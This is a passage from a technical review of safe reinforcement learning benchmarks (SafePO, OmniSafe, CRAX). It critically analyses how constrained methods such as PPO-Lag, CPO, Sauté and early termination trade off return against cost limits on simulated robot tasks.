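Denser hazards lower the safe methods' returns far more than the choice of method does. The raw scores also cover level 2, where hazards are denser, so we can tell whether the task or the constraint has become harder. For Car on the Goal task, PPO's return hardly changes at level 2 (32.6 to 31.6), so the task itself is about equally hard. TRPO-Lag's return falls from 27.5 to 3.3, and its cost rises from 27 to 47. The pattern is the same for Ant, Doggo and Racecar, where no safe method gets more than an eighth of PPO's return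 on the level 2 Goal task. Ray and colleagues found a similar drop in 2019, but they reported averages relative to PPO, which did not show how PPO's own return had changed.

### When PPO itself fails

The highest normalised return in the comparison is RCPO's 5.30 for pushing a box with the Point robot. This is RCPO's raw return of 4.35 divided by PPO's 0.82. PPO, which is free to ignore safety, had barely learned the task, so the ratio is large even though RCPO's return was modest.

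Later experiments confirm that 4.35 is an ordinary return. *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues, 2025) reports an average return of 4.38, at a cost of 25.35, for PPO-Lag trained on the same task for 35 million steps with 10 seeds. The standard deviation of the return across seeds was 2.05, so results vary greatly from run to run. In SafePO's runs, PPO-Lag had earned a return of 0.80, which appears as a respectable 0.98 in the table of normalised scores.

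This task contributes a third of RCPO's total return on the 20 navigation tasks. RCPO has the highest average return, followed by CPO and TRPO-Lag, but excluding this task reverses the order of the three.

The problem is milder on the other Push tasks. PPO's return is at most 1.13 on all five, while on the level 1 Goal tasks it ranges from 11 to 82. A change of 0.1 in raw return shifts the normalised score by 0.2 for Racecar on Push, where PPO's return is 0.50, but by about 0.001 for Ant on Goal. The averages count both shifts in full, although the first may be due to chance alone.

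Circle has a different anomaly. With the Point robot, PPO-Lag, CUP and FOCOPS reach 82% to 86% of PPO's return, whereas TRPO-Lag, CPPO-PID, RCPO and CPO reach 166% to 172%. Car shows a similar split. A constraint cannot raise the best possible return, and nothing about CPPO-PID should make its return twice that of PPO-Lag. On the Point version of Circle, Spoor and colleagues measured returns of 46.1 for CPPO-PID and 41.8 for PPO-Lag, while SafePO's figures are 93.8 and 47.0. A near doubling for only some methods looks more like a difference in settings, such as reward scale or episode length, than like better learning.

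Excluding these two Circle tasks and Point Push lowers CPPO-PID's average return from 0.30 to 0.14 and TRPO-Lag's from 0.63 to 0.51. It also weakens one of Ji and colleagues' general findings, that second-order methods perform better on navigation tasks and worse on velocity tasks. Second-order methods, such as TRPO, use the curvature of the distance between the old and new policies to compute each update. In SafePO these are TRPO-Lag, RCPO, CPO and PCPO. Without the three excluded tasks, TRPO-Lag, RCPO and CPO still have clearly higher navigation returns than the first-order methods, but PCPO does not.

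### What the episodic costs reveal about training

The evidence on harm during training comes from a bar chart that sorts each method's episodic costs into bands, from "Strongly Safe" to "Strongly Unsafe". The chart covers 40 navigation tasks but only six velocity tasks. The accompanying text does not define the cut-offs between the bands.

PPO-Lag spends more of its training than CPO in both extreme bands, as expected from its stronger oscillation, while CPO's costs are more concentrated. The SafePO documentation, which describes the distribution of episodic cost over all of training, also reports that CPO exceeds the limit more often than PPO-Lag and that PPO-Lag's episodic cost is lower overall.

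These findings are compatible, and which method does better depends on the measure. Suppose one run has an episodic cost of 45 for 40% of training and 5 for the rest, while another stays at 30 throughout. The first run has the lower cost rate, averaging 21 against 30, and it breaks the limit of 25 less often. But its cumulative violation is higher, at 0.4 × 20 / 25 = 0.32 against 5 / 25 = 0.20.

The bands do not show whether the actual runs of PPO-Lag and CPO differed in this way. They do not distinguish an episodic cost of 100 from one of 400 if both count as strongly unsafe, and they do not show when in training the worst episodes occurred. PPO-Lag's lower overall cost suggests that its cost rate was lower than CPO's, as it was in 2019, but its cumulative violation could have been higher or lower.

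SafePO's settings make some early harm likely. Its Lagrangian methods start with a cost weight of 0.001, so cost has almost no effect on training at first. While the cost stays above the limit, the weight rises by about 0.035 per update, and each update uses 20,000 steps of experience. Reaching a weight of 1 would take about 29 updates, or 580,000 steps. Ji and colleagues note that a higher starting weight makes exploration safer but may stop the agent from completing the task.

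Changing the rule for the weight also seems to have made training safer, with almost no loss of reward. During training, CPPO-PID earned similar rewards to PPO-Lag but entered the "Strongly Unsafe" band less often and spent more time in the "Safe" band. This is consistent with the steadier costs that Stooke and colleagues had found.

A researcher who read only the final scores would prefer PPO-Lag, although CPPO-PID does better in the chart. On the 20 navigation tasks, CPPO-PID ends above the cost limit on 11 and PPO-Lag on six. If a method's cost swings widely, its final score depends on where in the swing training stops, and PPO-Lag may have stopped when its cost was low. The results may also differ because the chart includes level 2 tasks and the final scores don't.

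The advantage of the PID rule also depends on the task and the limit. Spoor and colleagues compared it with the ordinary rule on eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks, averaging over the last 5% of training, and found that neither was consistently better. With a limit of 25, the PID rule ended at a higher cost on Point Goal (30.8 against 25.5), but on Push it had a higher return (5.49 against 4.38) and a lower cost (20.4 against 25.4). These results are weak evidence against the rule as SafePO uses it, because SafePO's proportional term is 1,000 times larger and Spoor and colleagues set the term that responds to rising cost to zero.

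### The same algorithm in different code

Ji and colleagues checked their library, SafePO, by running four algorithms both in it and in older implementations. For CPO, TRPO-Lag and PPO-Lag, they used the code OpenAI released with Safety Gym. They also ran CPO and TRPO-Lag in the RL-Safety-Algorithms library, and FOCOPS in its inventors' original code. The table below averages the results over four navigation tasks (Button and Goal, each with the Point and Car robots).

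| Algorithm | Code | Return | Cost (limit = 1) | Tasks over the limit, out of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | SafePO | 0.44 | 1.52 | 4 |
| CPO | OpenAI | 0.70 | 2.79 | 4 |
| CPO | RL-Safety-Algorithms | 0.18 | 2.46 | 4 |
| TRPO-Lag | SafePO | 0.44 | 1.09 | 3 |
| TRPO-Lag | OpenAI | 0.40 | 0.92 | 1 |
| TRPO-Lag | RL-Safety-Algorithms | 0.26 | 0.78 | 0 |
| PPO-Lag | SafePO | 0.28 | 0.92 | 2 |
| PPO-Lag | OpenAI | 0.34 | 0.73 | 0 |
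| FOCOPS | SafePO | 0.34 | 1.25 | 3 |
| FOCOPS | Original | 0.71 | 3.44 | 4 |

OpenAI's code seems to have made CPO look unnecessarily bad in 2019. OpenAI's implementation ends at 2.79 times the cost limit, and SafePO's at 1.52 times. But all three implementations exceed the limit on all four tasks, so a better implementation reduces CPO's overshoot on these tasks but doesn't eliminate it.

CPO's results vary widely between implementations. With Car on the Goal task, it earns 0.78 of PPO's return at 1.63 times the cost limit in SafePO, 0.94 at 2.49 times in OpenAI's code, and 0.46 at 1.25 times in RL-Safety-Algorithms, so the implementations with higher return also have higher cost. With Point on Goal, RL-Safety-Algorithms does worse than SafePO on both measures, with a return of 0.28 at 2.05 times the limit, against 0.78 at 1.10 times.

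FOCOPS varies even more between implementations. With the Car robot on the Button task, SafePO's version hardly presses any buttons, getting 0.04 of PPO's return at 1.21 times the cost limit. The original implementation presses many and gets 0.53 of PPO's return, but its episodic cost is about 150, or 6.02 times the limit.

Differences this large can change a ranking. FOCOPS has a lower cost than CPO when both use SafePO's code, but the original FOCOPS code has a higher cost than any of the three versions of CPO.

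The Lagrangian methods' results vary less between implementations, with average costs between 0.73 and 1.09 times the limit. This may be because they adjust to measured cost, which can compensate for errors elsewhere, but that cannot be the whole explanation because FOCOPS also adjusts a weight on cost. Even small differences matter when a ranking depends on whether a method meets the limit. TRPO-Lag, for example, meets it on average in OpenAI's code but not in SafePO.

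Ji and colleagues concluded that SafePO performs at least as well as the older programs. They based this on the ratio of average return to average cost over ten tasks, the four above and the six velocity tasks. SafePO has the higher ratio for every algorithm, for example 0.64 against 0.41 for PPO-Lag.

The ratio is a poor measure of safe performance because it keeps rising as cost falls below the limit. A method with a return of 0.3 and a cost of 0.2 scores 1.5, while one with a return of 0.9 and a cost of 1.0 scores 0.9, although both meet the limit and the second has three times the return. On the four navigation tasks, OpenAI's PPO-Lag has a higher average return and a lower average cost than SafePO's.

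SafePO's advantage for PPO-Lag comes from the velocity tasks, where its average return is 0.55, compared with 0.30 for OpenAI's version. The gap is largest on Humanoid, where all three algorithms in OpenAI's code reach between 0.05 and 0.07 of PPO's return, while the same algorithms in SafePO reach 0.71 or 0.72. The three algorithms handle cost differently but perform similarly poorly in OpenAI's code, so the cause is probably something they share, such as the network or the training settings, and probably has little to do with safety.

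## OmniSafe: twenty algorithms under one cost limit

OmniSafe, a software library from Peking University, runs 20 algorithms on Safety-Gymnasium tasks, so differences between implementations matter less than when each method comes from a separate library. Ji, Zhou and colleagues (2023) introduced it in *OmniSafe*, partly to replace the code that OpenAI had released with Safety Gym and then stopped maintaining.

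OmniSafe's team overlaps heavily with the one behind Safety-Gymnasium and SafePO, and some of the results look the same. In both comparisons, TRPO-Lag's final cost on the Humanoid velocity task is 2.38 times the limit, and PPO's cost averages about 740 over the six velocity tasks. The two projects probably shared some training runs, so their agreement on velocity tasks does not independently confirm the results.

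### What the tables contain

*On-Policy Algorithms*, part of OmniSafe's documentation, reports the main results. On-policy algorithms learn only from experience gathered with the current policy. Four of the 20 ignore cost (TRPO, PPO and two older algorithms). The other 16 are safe methods, including all eight from SafePO's main comparison, plus P3O, a PID-Lagrangian version of TRPO, and versions of PPO and TRPO with Sauté, Simmer or early termination.

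Each training run lasts 10 million steps with a cost limit of 25. The runs cover six velocity tasks and eight navigation tasks. The navigation tasks combine the Point and Car robots with the Goal and Button jobs at both hazard levels. A name such as CarGoal1 gives the robot, the job and the level.

The tables report final return and final cost. Cost during training appears only as curves, without a cost rate, cumulative cost or cumulative violation for any method. Researchers could calculate these measures from the raw data and training logs that OmniSafe also provides, but its rankings are based on the finished policies.

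The published script repeats each velocity run with five seeds. The main table gives a spread (±) after each average without defining it, but a neighbouring table describes its spreads as standard deviations over 10 evaluations and several seeds. On CarGoal1, FOCOPS has a cost of 31.66 ± 93.51. This spread cannot be the standard deviation of five seed averages, because five non-negative numbers with an average of 31.66 have a standard deviation of at most 71. It must therefore also include differences between individual episodes. If it covers 50 independent episodes, the average has a standard error of about 13, which is too large to tell whether FOCOPS met the limit of 25.

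The 2024 journal version of the paper has no results tables and refers readers to the documentation, where the Sauté and Simmer scores on goal tasks differ from those of 2023. Further changes may be rare, since OpenTrain, a website that tracks research code, recorded in June 2026 that OmniSafe's code was last updated 460 days earlier.

### On velocity tasks, most methods end up in the same place

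The table shows two velocity tasks, with PPO for reference.

| Method | Ant return | Ant cost | Humanoid return | Humanoid cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 5,978 ± 886 | 958 ± 135 | 9,116 ± 597 | 960 ± 7 |
| PPO-Lag | 3,262 ± 80 | 12.1 ± 6.6 | 6,624 ± 26 | 5.9 ± 9.5 |
| TRPO-Lag | 3,042 ± 181 | 19.5 ± 20.2 | 6,551 ± 58 | 59.6 ± 117.4 |
| RCPO | 3,140 ± 110 | 12.3 ± 3.1 | 6,287 ± 151 | 19.5 ± 7.7 |
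| CPPO-PID | 3,213 ± 147 | 14.3 ± 7.4 | 6,579 ± 56 | 3.8 ± 3.6 |
| TRPO-PID | 3,053 ± 140 | 15.2 ± 3.7 | 6,408 ± 254 | 7.4 ± 11.3 |
| CPO | 3,099 ± 79 | 14.1 ± 3.4 | 6,465 ± 80 | 0.2 ± 0.4 |
| PCPO | 2,257 ± 48 | 10.4 ± 5.2 | 5,852 ± 78 | 0.2 ± 0.5 |
| CUP | 3,216 ± 347 | 18.3 ± 17.1 | 6,110 ± 498 | 24.7 ± 20.5 |
| FOCOPS | 3,184 ± 306 | 14.8 ± 6.4 | 6,489 ± 35 | 13.9 ± 39.3 |
| P3O | 2,637 ± 181 | 20.7 ± 10.2 | 6,342 ± 82 | 126.4 ± 193.8 |
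| PPO-Sauté | 2,979 ± 94 | 16.8 ± 0.9 | 6,401 ± 32 | 17.1 ± 2.4 |
| TRPO-Sauté | 2,508 ± 64 | 8.0 ± 0.4 | 5,759 ± 76 | 15.8 ± 1.4 |
| PPO-Simmer | 2,945 ± 61 | 16.2 ± 0.7 | 6,402 ± 58 | 11.1 ± 5.4 |
| TRPO-Simmer | 3,019 ± 66 | 16.5 ± 0.2 | 6,411 ± 44 | 13.0 ± 2.7 |
| PPO, early termination | 2,802 ± 20 | 0.2 ± 0.1 | 6,321 ± 36 | 0.0 ± 0.0 |
| TRPO, early termination | 3,053 ± 58 | 0.4 ± 0.2 | 6,332 ± 90 | 0.0 ± 0.0 |

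All 16 safe methods meet the cost limit on Ant, and 13 of them earn between 47% and 55% of PPO's return. On Humanoid, every safe method earns between 63% and 73% of PPO's return, and only TRPO-Lag and P3O exceed the limit. Across all six velocity tasks, five of the 96 results exceed the limit.

With returns this close, differences in final cost are more informative than a ranking by return alone. On Ant, TRPO with early termination earns the same return as TRPO-Lag, at a cost of 0.4 instead of 19.5. On Humanoid, it has zero cost and 97% of TRPO-Lag's return. Reducing cost from the limit to almost zero sacrifices little or no return on these two tasks, presumably because an agent can run slightly below the speed limit and hardly ever cross it.

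### On navigation tasks, two thirds of the results exceed the limit

The same methods scatter widely once there are hazards to avoid.

| Method | CarGoal1 return | CarGoal1 cost | PointButton1 return | PointButton1 cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 33.4 ± 2.9 | 58.1 ± 42.1 | 27.0 ± 6.1 | 152.5 ± 80.4 |
| PPO-Lag | 13.3 ± 9.3 | 21.7 ± 32.1 | 4.6 ± 4.7 | 20.8 ± 35.8 |
| TRPO-Lag | 27.0 ± 1.8 | 26.8 ± 5.6 | 6.9 ± 1.8 | 31.2 ± 20.6 |
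| RCPO | 18.7 ± 2.7 | 23.1 ± 12.6 | 3.7 ± 4.5 | 26.3 ± 9.2 |
| CPPO-PID | 10.6 ± 2.5 | 30.7 ± 7.5 | 1.2 ± 1.0 | 29.4 ± 12.1 |
| TRPO-PID | 25.5 ± 1.3 | 28.9 ± 7.7 | 6.4 ± 1.4 | 27.9 ± 13.3 |
| CPO | 25.5 ± 2.7 | 43.3 ± 14.4 | 4.0 ± 4.5 | 40.0 ± 4.5 |
| PCPO | 21.6 ± 2.9 | 38.4 ± 8.4 | 2.7 ± 1.8 | 49.4 ± 36.8 |
| CUP | 6.1 ± 7.0 | 36.1 ± 89.6 | 3.5 ± 7.1 | 39.6 ± 54.3 |
| FOCOPS | 15.2 ± 10.8 | 31.7 ± 93.5 | 5.9 ± 7.7 | 38.2 ± 43.0 |
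| P3O | −1.1 ± 6.9 | 50.6 ± 99.2 | −0.3 ± 1.5 | 52.9 ± 85.6 |
| PPO-Sauté | 7.1 ± 5.4 | 21.7 ± 29.1 | −1.5 ± 1.0 | 22.6 ± 13.9 |
| TRPO-Sauté | 16.7 ± 10.6 | 23.6 ± 26.4 | −3.1 ± 3.5 | 9.0 ± 3.9 |
| PPO-Simmer | 8.5 ± 7.2 | 19.0 ± 25.6 | −2.0 ± 1.4 | 12.8 ± 7.8 |
| TRPO-Simmer | 15.1 ± 13.4 | 23.2 ± 19.8 | −1.4 ± 0.4 | 2.1 ± 1.7 |
| PPO, early termination | 17.9 ± 1.5 | 21.6 ± 0.8 | 7.5 ± 8.5 | 24.3 ± 4.0 |
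| TRPO, early termination | 22.1 ± 3.1 | 18.0 ± 1.4 | 9.5 ± 7.9 | 25.0 ± 0.0 |

Early termination changes how long an episode lasts, so the methods that use it need separate treatment. The other 14 safe methods exceed the cost limit in 75 of their 112 results on the eight navigation tasks. CPO and P3O exceed it on all eight, and P3O also gets almost no return on any of them.

On CarGoal1, safe methods can still earn most of the unconstrained return. TRPO-Lag earns 81% of PPO's return at a cost of 26.8, so close to the limit that the excess may be noise. The choice of underlying algorithm matters as much as the method of handling cost. For each of the five methods that OmniSafe pairs with both PPO and TRPO, the TRPO version earns more, and for three of them it earns more than twice as much. Without a constraint, TRPO earns only 10% more than PPO.

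Most methods learn almost nothing on the button tasks. Of the 14, only PPO-Lag meets the cost limit on PointButton1 with a positive return, which is 17% of PPO's. With the Car robot, none of the 14 has a return above 1.49 on either button task, while PPO's returns are 17.5 and 21.4. More than half of those 14 methods' returns are negative, which is possible because the agent loses reward when it moves away from its target.

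Agents that earn little return can still incur high costs. On CarButton1, PPO-Lag earns a return of 0.33 at a cost of 55.5, perhaps partly because the gremlins keep moving and can hit a robot that is standing still.

### Sauté and Simmer give every episode a budget

An agent can meet a limit on average cost even if its costs vary widely between episodes. In *Sauté RL*, Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022) trained TRPO-Lag and CPO to balance a double pendulum. Both met the limit on average, but their costs were low from some starting positions and high from others. Sauté is meant to prevent this by penalising the agent once it has used up an episode's cost budget. *Effects of Safety State Augmentation on Safe Exploration* (2022) introduced Simmer, a variant of Sauté with a changing budget.

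This works well on velocity tasks. PPO-Sauté and both versions of Simmer end with costs of about 16 to 18 on most of them, while TRPO-Sauté's range from about 8 to 16. An average below 25 is expected, because if no episode may exceed the limit and episodes vary, the average has to be lower. The spreads are also very small, for example 16.1 ± 0.1 for PPO-Simmer on HalfCheetah. PPO-Simmer still earns at least 90% of PPO-Lag's return on every velocity task and more than PPO-Lag on three of the six.

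The button results are much worse. Sauté and Simmer, each combined with PPO and TRPO, have negative returns in all 16 of their results on the four button tasks. TRPO-Simmer has the lowest cost on PointButton1, at 2.14, but its return of −1.36 means that the agent hardly attempts the task. Five of the 16 results have both a negative return and a cost above the limit.

One likely reason is that the budget runs out early. PPO's cost on CarButton1 is 374 per 1,000 steps, so an agent that moved like PPO would use up a budget of 25 in about 67 steps. For the remaining 93% of the episode it would receive only penalties, which carry no information about pressing buttons. On a velocity task, training starts under the limit, because a robot that cannot yet run cannot break a speed limit. It can first learn to move and then learn which speeds are too high. OmniSafe's developers saw some methods incur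 no violations on Humanoid in the first million steps, apparently because the robot had not yet learned to run.

The size of the penalty may be another reason. PPO earns about 6 points per step on Ant but less than 0.03 per step on PointButton1, so a penalty that is mild on Ant could outweigh all the reward on PointButton1. Sootla and colleagues noted that Safety Gym's small rewards make Sauté harder to use. They still got reasonable results on goal tasks, where only a few episodes broke the limit and most earned as much as TRPO-Lag's.

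The revised scores suggest that settings or errors in the code greatly affect the results. In the 2023 tables, TRPO-Sauté had a return of 1.89 on CarGoal1 at a cost of 4.9. Its return is now 16.67, almost nine times as high, at a cost of 23.6, which is still within the limit. The returns of Sauté and Simmer rose on every goal task, but their button-task scores are unchanged since 2023 and may therefore be a poor guide to what the methods can do.

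Even a perfect result on every task would not show whether training was safe, because OmniSafe's tables don't measure violations during training. Sootla and colleagues state that Sauté does not address these violations.

### Early termination and the cost of exactly 25.00

Early termination limits cost during training by ending each episode once its cost reaches the limit of 25. In OmniSafe's tables, 10 of its 16 navigation results have a cost of exactly 25.00, with a spread of 0.00, which Ji, Zhou and colleagues attribute to the stopping rule. Since no episode can go above 25, an average of exactly 25.00 means that every evaluated episode reached the limit. On these tasks, the agents did not learn to stay within the limit and were stopped by the rule when they reached it.

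The rule limits the cost per episode but not the cost per step. An episode that stops at a cost of 25 after 250 steps has a cost rate of 25 / 250 = 0.1, four times the target of 0.025. Over 10 million steps, such episodes accumulate a cost of 1 million, whereas full-length episodes exactly at the limit would accumulate 250,000. Cumulative violation would be zero in both cases because no episode exceeds the limit, and the training curve of episodic cost would be a flat line at 25 in both.

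More generally, an agent that spends a budget of $b$ in $\tau$ steps meets the target only if

$$\frac{b}{\tau} \le 0.025, \quad \text{or} \quad \tau \ge 40\,b .$$

The episode has to last its full 1,000 steps with a budget of 25, but 40 steps are enough with a budget of 1, which ends the episode at the first unsafe step.

The original method mostly used this stricter rule. In *Safe Exploration by Solving Early Terminated MDP*, Sun, Xu and colleagues (2021) tested it on tasks including PointGoal1 and CarGoal1, and stopped each episode at the first cost even though the nominal limits were 25 and 50. On the Car task they also tried allowing the full budget, adding the remaining budget and time to the observations. Stopping at the first cost gave lower cost and higher return.

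Stopping so early means the agent sees only the area it can reach before its first mistake, a problem Sun and colleagues call limited state visitation. To address it, they added a recurrent network to TD3, an algorithm that reuses old experience. The network summarises recent steps and helps the agent generalise to unfamiliar situations. In a difficult maze with lava, this agent succeeded in eight of 10 runs, compared with one for PPO-Lag. OmniSafe's versions use a different budget and learning algorithm from the original, so its results do not directly test that method.

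Sun and colleagues also proved that, in a deterministic task, early termination leads to the same best policy as the original limit if the reward for being stopped, $r_e$, is low enough. The best achievable return with termination is

$$\max\big\{V_{\text{safe}},\; V_{\text{unsafe}} + r_e\big\},$$

where $V_{\text{safe}}$ is the best return within the limit and $V_{\text{unsafe}}$ is the most that an agent can earn before the rule stops it. If a careful policy earns 1 on a button task and a reckless one earns 4.5 before it is stopped, the penalty for stopping has to exceed 3.5. Otherwise the reckless policy is the better choice. The averages of exactly 25.00 suggest that OmniSafe's agents faced too small a penalty, or none, although they may simply have failed to find a careful policy.

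### Whether the button scores are comparable

PPO with early termination earns 4.47 on CarButton1, compared with 0.33 for PPO-Lag, but its episodes ended early and the table doesn't give their length. At PPO's pace of 17.5 points per 1,000 steps, earning 4.47 would take about 255 steps, which gives a cost rate of 0.098. An agent that earned points more slowly would have needed more steps, so its cost rate would have been lower.

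PPO-Lag runs for all 1,000 steps, and any accident in the last 750 adds to its cost. One way to compare the methods more fairly is to estimate the return plain PPO would earn if it were stopped at a cost of 25. If reward and cost accumulate evenly, that is PPO's return multiplied by 25 and divided by its cost.

| Task | PPO switched off at 25 (estimate) | PPO-Lag | PPO trained with early termination |
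|---|---|---|---|
| AntVelocity | 156 | 3,262 | 2,802 |
| HumanoidVelocity | 237 | 6,624 | 6,321 |
| CarGoal1 | 14.4 | 13.3 | 17.9 |
| PointButton1 | 4.4 | 4.6 | 7.5 |
| CarButton1 | 1.2 | 0.3 | 4.5 |

On the three navigation tasks, plain PPO, which ignores cost, would do about as well as PPO-Lag or better if its episodes were cut short. Much of early termination's advantage over PPO-Lag therefore comes from the shorter episode. But the agents trained with early termination also get higher returns than the estimate for plain PPO with shortened episodes, and on CarButton1 their return is almost four times as high at the same cost. They seem to have learned to press more buttons per accident. The evidence is weaker on PointButton1, where the return of 7.5 has a spread of 8.5.

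The button scores are comparable with the others only if stopping is an acceptable way to be safe. A warehouse robot could freeze and wait for someone to reset it, so the reward it earned before stopping still counts, but a car in traffic can't just stop, so the harm would include what happens after the cut-off. Training a physical robot this way would also require about 39,000 resets in 10 million steps if episodes last 255 steps.

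This problem does not arise on Ant and Humanoid, where final costs are between 0 and 0.4. Any episode that ended early did so long before using up the budget, so the returns can be compared with those of any other method.

### Methods that need less experience

Ray and colleagues suggested in 2019 that methods which reuse past experience or learn a model of their environment might cause less harm. OmniSafe has results for both kinds of method.

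Off-policy algorithms store old experience and learn from it repeatedly. OmniSafe's *Off-Policy Algorithms* covers three of them (DDPG, TD3 and SAC), each tested alone, with the ordinary Lagrangian rule, and with the PID-Lagrangian rule. Training lasts 1 million steps on most velocity tasks and 3 million on Humanoid and four navigation tasks without buttons. On CarGoal1, TD3 with the PID rule reaches a return of 27.3 with a cost of 9.5. Its return is slightly higher than TRPO-Lag's, with about a third of the final cost and less than a third of the training.

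Shorter training also limits the total cost a run can accumulate. A run of 3 million steps has 3,000 full-length episodes. Unconstrained TD3 ends with an episode cost of 69.7 on CarGoal1, and a run that unsafe from start to finish would accumulate a cost of about 209,000. An on-policy run that stayed exactly at the limit for 10 million steps would accumulate 250,000, although its cost rate would be lower, at 0.025 per step against 0.070. Kuznetsov argues more generally in *Safer Reinforcement Learning by Going Off-policy* that needing fewer samples means fewer safety penalties, and reports better safety at equal performance for off-policy algorithms.

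The advantage does not extend to every task. On Ant, no off-policy method that meets the limit earns more than 2,078, compared with about 3,000 for most on-policy methods, though the on-policy methods trained ten times as long. On HalfCheetah, SAC-Lag and PPO-Lag earn almost the same return, 2,834 and 2,946. Their normalised scores differ much more, at 25% and 43% of the return each algorithm earns without a limit, because the unconstrained SAC agent runs much faster than the unconstrained PPO agent.

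Model-based methods can plan ahead to avoid accidents. In the 2023 tables of Ji, Zhou and colleagues, a planning method called SafeLOOP gets a return of 22.1 on CarGoal1 at a cost of 0.16, after 1 million steps and with a cost limit of 1 instead of 25. LOOP, the version that ignores cost, gets a return of 25.4 at a cost of 62.6. SafeLOOP avoids almost all of that cost and keeps 87% of the return. On PointGoal1 it keeps 91% of the return. Both tasks are easy, and the tables have no model-based results for the button tasks.

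Offline methods learn entirely from recorded data, so training causes no accidents beyond those that occurred during data collection. OmniSafe tested four of these methods on four tasks with a cost limit of 25. All 16 final policies exceeded the limit, with costs from 41 to 137.

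## CRAX: violations during training measured over 500 million steps

SafePO and OmniSafe rank methods by their finished policies. CRAX, which Tomilin and colleagues released in June 2026, also scores methods during training. They measured cumulative violation, the average excess over the cost limit as a fraction of that limit, and how quickly each method learns.

CRAX runs the physics simulation on a graphics processor, simulating thousands of copies of a task at once. On the same machine, Safety-Gymnasium peaked at 3,000 to 20,000 steps per second, while CRAX reached about 340,000 on Humanoid Velocity and about a million on two simpler tasks. Tomilin and colleagues could therefore train each method for 500 million steps, 50 times as many as in OmniSafe's runs, and repeat every run with ten seeds. Their experiments took two weeks on one processor, and they estimate that Safety-Gymnasium would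 have needed almost a year.

### Eight tasks at three levels

| Task | What earns reward | What is unsafe | Steps per episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point Goal | Reaching goals | Touching or entering hazards | 1,000 |
| Point Push | Pushing a block into goals | Touching or entering hazards | 2,000 |
| Point Circle | Circling at a set distance | Leaving the arena; hazards at higher levels | 1,000 |
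| Reacher Reach | Moving a robot arm's tip to a target | Moving the arm through hazards | 200 |
| Humanoid Velocity | Running forward | Exceeding a speed limit | 2,000 |
| Humanoid Height | Moving forward | Rising above a height limit | 1,000 |
| Walker Pathway | Walking forward | Stepping in hazard zones, or falling | 2,000 |
| Spider Lift | Walking forward on six legs | Putting certain feet on the ground | 500 |

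Each task has three levels. The higher levels add hazards or tighten the rule the robot must obey, and in Point Push they also make the goal move. The cost limit is always 25 per episode, but episodes differ in length, so an agent exactly at the limit averages a cost of 0.125 per step on Reacher Reach and 0.0125 on Humanoid Velocity.

Tomilin and colleagues compared PPO with seven safe methods. Six appear in earlier comparisons: PPO-Lag, PPO-Sauté, P3O, FOCOPS, CRPO and PPO-PID, which SafePO and OmniSafe call CPPO-PID. The seventh, PPO-Cost, subtracts the cost from the reward at a fixed weight of 1. They did not test CPO, TRPO-Lag, early termination or any method that learns a model of its environment.

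### A check against Safety-Gymnasium

Point Goal and Point Push are based on Safety-Gymnasium's tasks, but Tomilin and colleagues deliberately made them harder, with walls, more goals and denser hazards of mixed shapes and sizes. Scores on these tasks are therefore not comparable with Safety-Gymnasium's.

Velocity tasks are easier to match across benchmarks because each has a standard simulated body and one speed limit. Tomilin and colleagues used Ant, for which both benchmarks set the limit at 2.62. They trained OmniSafe's PPO-Lag in Safety-Gymnasium and their own PPO-Lag in CRAX, for 2 million steps with ten seeds each. Both reached a return close to 3,000, and their cost oscillated around 25.

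The two versions differed more during training. Return levelled off after about 1 million steps in CRAX and about 1.9 million in Safety-Gymnasium, and CRAX's cost overshot the limit by less. The physics and the PPO code both differ, so some gap is unsurprising. Cumulative violation measures this overshoot, so it can vary with the software even for the same method on nearly the same task. The check therefore supports CRAX's final scores better than its training-time scores.

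### Final results

Tomilin and colleagues awarded a win to the method with the highest final return among those with an average cost below 25. Eight tasks at three levels give 24 possible wins.

| Method | Wins, out of 24 | Task levels with cost below 25 |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 2 | 12% |
| PPO-Cost | 1 | 50% |
| PPO-Lag | 2 | 96% |
| PPO-PID | 1 | 79% |
| PPO-Sauté | 1 | 25% |
| P3O | 8 | 71% |
| FOCOPS | 6 | 83% |
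| CRPO | 3 | 58% |

PPO-Lag is the most reliably safe method but rarely has the highest return. It exceeds the cost limit only on Point Circle at level 1, where its cost is 25.3. At higher levels, its return is often far lower than the limit requires. On Reacher Reach at level 2, for example, its return is 66.6 at a cost of 24.9, while CRPO's is 186.9 at a cost of 23.0.

The count of wins depends on very small differences in cost. On Point Goal at level 1, PPO-Lag wins with a return of 34.3 at a cost of 24.9, because FOCOPS earned 37.2 but its cost of 25.1 was over the limit. If any cost up to 27.5 counted as safe, P3O would have seven wins, FOCOPS six and CRPO five, which barely separates them. A win also counts the same however low the return is. P3O wins Spider Lift at level 3 with a return of 0.1, while PPO earns 15.6.

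Some of the returns on Point Goal look wrong. At level 1, all eight methods earn between 27 and 38. At level 2, which has more hazards, FOCOPS, P3O and PPO-Sauté earn between 61 and 74, while the other five fall to 30 or less. PPO-Sauté has a higher cost than PPO (126.9 against 97.3) but earns twice the return, which is evidence against the idea that the lower returns might come from solid obstacles slowing down robots that ignore them. A difference in settings or task versions seems more likely than a real difference between methods. The same split appears at level 3, and P3O and FOCOPS each have one win that depends on it.

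The next table gives final return and final cost at level 1 for PPO and four of the safe methods. Of the safe methods, only these four have training-time results, and only for level 1.

| Task | PPO | PPO-Lag | PPO-PID | P3O | FOCOPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point Goal | 36.6 / 100.4 | 34.3 / 24.9 | 34.0 / 24.9 | 33.6 / 25.2 | 37.2 / 25.1 |
| Point Push | 64.5 / 227.7 | 26.6 / 17.6 | 17.2 / 19.9 | 47.7 / 26.7 | 64.3 / 24.4 |
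| Point Circle | 127.0 / 45.0 | 89.9 / 25.3 | 90.5 / 21.8 | 96.7 / 29.0 | 88.7 / 32.5 |
| Reacher Reach | 205.9 / 84.8 | 100.2 / 23.9 | 89.4 / 23.4 | 98.6 / 24.6 | 149.4 / 24.6 |
| Spider Lift | 16.8 / 59.5 | 15.5 / 9.6 | 15.4 / 12.4 | 16.6 / 12.1 | 0.4 / 1.6 |
| Humanoid Velocity | 5,376 / 1,153 | 2,443 / 12.0 | 2,416 / 14.3 | 1,626 / 19.3 | 228 / 3.1 |
| Humanoid Height | 5,230 / 20.2 | 2,793 / 6.4 | 3,717 / 7.6 | 2,329 / 6.9 | 2,564 / 6.4 |
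| Walker Pathway | 8,262 / 15.0 | 8,974 / 16.6 | 4,633 / 12.6 | 9,137 / 16.2 | 877 / 6.2 |

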